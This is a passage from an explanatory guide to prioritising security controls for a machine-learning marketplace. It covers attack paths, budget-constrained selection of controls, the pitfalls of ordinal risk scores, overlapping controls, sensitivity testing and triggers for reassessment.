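| Control | Weeks | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned packages and isolated builds | 5 | 12 of 16 (bad package) |
| Short-lived credentials | 5 | 9 of 15 (stolen credential) |
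| Format rule and scan | 4 | 12 of 15 (model file that runs code) |
| Signature check | 6 | 9 of 10 (swapped model) |
| Server authentication | 3 | 9 of 10 (open server) |
| Query limits | 2 | 3 of 9 (extraction) |

All six controls would take 25 weeks. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose among them, so a program can quickly calculate how many weeks each combination takes and how many points it removes. The best combination that fits into 12 weeks is packages, scan and authentication, which removes 12 + 12 + 9 = 33 of the 75 points.

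This list has the stolen credential and the swapped model as separate events, but the attack graph showed that a thief with the development credential can write to the registry and replace the model. The analyst adds this path as a seventh threat with a likelihood of 3 and a damage of 5, which raises the total by 15 points to 90. Short-lived credentials would remove 9 of those 15 points because many stolen credentials would expire before the thief used them. Signature checks would remove 12 because the server would refuse most replacements.

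| Set of controls | Weeks | Removed without the path | Removed with the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages, scan, authentication | 12 | 33 | 33 |
| Credentials, scan, authentication | 12 | 30 | 39 |
| Scan, signatures, query limits | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Packages, credentials, query limits | 12 | 24 | 33 |

The best set is now credentials, scan and authentication, which removes 39 of the 90 points, compared with 33 for the old choice. Bad packages still have the highest threat score, but their control is no longer in the set because the same five weeks spent on credentials now reduce two threats instead of one. An analyst who works through a threat list from the top, or scores each stage separately, will tend to undervalue controls that interrupt a path between stages.

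Before allocating any of the 12 weeks, the company should look for repairs that take almost no time. For example, an administrator can revoke the forgotten registry permission in minutes. If this lowers the path's likelihood from 3 to 1, the path's score falls to 5 and the old and new sets tie at 33. The likelihood may not fall that far if the attack graph still shows a route through the build jobs.

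Even the best set of controls leaves 51 points of risk, including all 16 for bad packages. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), an assessment of language models that look up documents before answering, likewise distinguishes inherent risk from the residual risk that remains after controls. The marketplace's manager should see a list of the remaining threats, because approving the budget also means accepting them for now.

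A control that doesn't fit the budget may be worth splitting. Pinning packages is mostly a change to configuration files, while isolating builds takes longer. If pinning alone took two weeks and removed 8 points, the company could combine it with the scan and signature checks. That set also takes 12 weeks and removes 12 + 21 + 8 = 41 points, two more than the previous best. The analyst has to list pinning and isolation as separate controls for the program to find this set.

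### Scores that aren't quantities

Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, so they give an order but not distances. A likelihood of 4 is higher than a likelihood of 2, but not necessarily twice as high. Multiplying two such ratings and adding the products treats it as twice as high.

Converting the levels to probabilities and dollars can change which risk ranks higher. Suppose likelihoods of 3 and 4 stand for 10% and 30% a year, and damages of 4 and 5 stand for $100,000 and $1 million. A bad package then has an expected cost of 30% × $100,000 = $30,000 a year, and a stolen credential has an expected cost of 10% × $1 million = $100,000 a year. The bad package has the higher score, 16 against 15, but less than a third of the expected cost.

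If each control removes the same share of a threat as before, the new set (credentials, scan and authentication) saves about $227,000 a year with the path included, compared with about $130,000 for the old set. Without the path, the new set still saves $167,000. It was therefore the best set in dollars from the start, and the old set ranked first only because of how the analyst combined the ratings. The probabilities are also guesses, but a colleague can use evidence to dispute an estimate of "10% a year", which nobody can do with a rating of 3.

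### Guessed effects and overlapping controls

Some of the effects are easier to check than others. The company can test server authentication by submitting a harmless job, and it can test the scan on published collections of malicious files, though an attacker may do something new.

The estimate for short-lived credentials is much harder to test, because it depends on whether the marketplace expects a thief who waits a week or one who can keep getting fresh credentials. The 60% in the example could easily be 30% or 80%.

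Overlap between controls causes a different error. Credentials remove 18 points on their own, signature checks remove 21, and together they take 11 weeks. A program that simply added the points would report 39, the same as the best set, which takes a week longer. But 9 + 12 = 21 of those points come from a path that has only 15. If the two controls fail independently, they leave 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of that path's points and remove the other 13.8. The correct total is then 9 + 9 + 13.8 = 31.8.

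In general, the program should maximise

Σ s_t · [1 − Π(1 − e_ct)]

without exceeding the budget. Here s_t is the score of threat t, e_ct is the share of it that control c removes, and the product runs over the chosen controls. Even this may be too optimistic, because controls don't always fail independently. An intruder who takes over the build service can obtain a fresh credential and sign the replacement model with it.

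Threats can also overlap. The path begins with a stolen credential and ends with a swapped model, and both were already on the list, so the analyst may have counted some harm twice. If every realistic swap begins with a stolen credential, the analyst should delete "swapped model" from the list. The best set stays the same, and its lead grows from three points to six. If swapping the model is the only serious thing a thief could do with the credential, the analyst should delete "stolen credential". The credentials control is then worth only 9 points, and the best set becomes scan, signatures and query limits, with 36. In the marketplace, the credential also gives access to private messages, so "stolen credential" should stay on the list, but its score should cover only the harm from exposing those messages.

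### Testing whether the choice survives

The simplest test is to change one number at a time until a different set of controls becomes the best choice. The table shows this test for the total effect of each control, with the path included.

| Control | Estimated effect | Credentials, scan and authentication remain best if the true effect is |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | 18 | above 15 |
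| Format rule and scan | 12 | above 6 |
| Server authentication | 9 | above 6 |
| Pinned packages and isolated builds | 12 | below 18 |
| Signature check | 21 | below 24 |
| Query limits | 3 | below 6 |

The scan's effect could fall by almost half without changing the decision. Package controls could never be chosen, because they would have to remove 18 points from a threat that has only 16. The decision is much more sensitive to the effect of short-lived credentials, which is also the hardest to estimate. The 18-point estimate assumes that they remove 60% of both threats, and at 50% the chosen set ties with scan, signatures and query limits.

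The analyst should also test whether the choice of controls depends on the path's score. If credentials remove 60% of the score and signatures remove 80%, the new set is best for any score between 5 and 30. The highest possible score is 25, so ratings of 10 and 20 lead to the same choice. The team can spend its time on the effect of credentials instead of debating the rating.

Changing one number at a time won't show how several small errors can add up. If the analyst has overestimated the effect of credentials by 10% and underestimated that of signatures by 10%, the set with scan, signatures and query limits wins by 38.1 to 37.2. To test many combinations of errors, a program can draw every number at random from a plausible range several thousand times and count how often each set wins. If the four effects that differ between the two leading sets can each be off by up to 20% in either direction,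 independently and with every value equally likely, the chosen set beats the other about 80% of the time.

Both leading sets include the format rule and scan, so the marketplace can start on those immediately. During the four weeks they take, someone can find out how long a stolen credential would actually remain useful and whether a thief could get a new one from a build job. The marketplace can then choose between credentials with authentication and signatures with query limits.

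The analyst should also show the best set for budgets a few weeks larger and smaller, because a manager who sees only the result for 12 weeks can't know how it would change. With 13 weeks, the best set is scan, signatures and authentication, which removes 42 points. The extra week replaces credentials with signatures rather than adding a control to the old set. The time estimates are at least as doubtful as the others, and a control that takes one week longer than planned can push the whole set over the limit.

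### When to reassess

No Starch Press' *Practical AI Security*, a textbook, recommends updating threat models regularly. A fixed schedule alone would be too slow for some changes. LiteLLM relaxed its release rule in the same week in which an attacker used the change. It is better to connect reassessment to events that alter a number in the calculation:

| Event | What to recalculate | How the marketplace would find out |
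|---|---|---|
| Someone changes a permission, network or release rule | Attack paths | Daily comparison of the live settings |
| The company adds a data source or a partner site | Threats and their likelihood | A required entry in the change request |
| The company replaces the classifier with a general language model | The whole threat list, which now needs prompt injection | The same change request |
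| Researchers publish a flaw in a loader or server | Likelihood of the threats it enables | Vulnerability alerts and scheduled updates |
| MITRE publishes a new dated release of ATLAS | The list of known techniques | A comparison with the previous release |
| A control fails a test | Its effect | Regular tests, such as trying a revoked key |
| An attack succeeds or nearly does | Likelihoods and effects | The incident report |

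Most of these events don't require a workshop, because a program can rebuild the attack graph and compare the control sets whenever the settings change, alerting a person only if a new path appears or a different set ranks first. The team can use the thresholds from the sensitivity test to decide how urgently to respond to new estimates. For example, it should reconsider at once if an audit shows that short-lived credentials remove only 14 points instead of 18, but it can wait if the scan's effect falls from 12 to 10.

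Later calculations should also use updated estimates of the work each control requires. Once the marketplace has built its test machine for models, keeping the scan takes a few hours a month instead of four weeks, so the program should count only the upkeep. The same applies to existing controls that the company might abandon. Otherwise the program may select a slightly better control to replace one that already works, without accounting for the weeks already spent on the working one.

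Some changes trigger no alert. For example, criminals may switch from mining cryptocurrency to stealing customer data, or contractors may raise their prices, which makes copying the model more attractive. The marketplace should therefore also review the full list on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, with someone present who didn't write the original scores.
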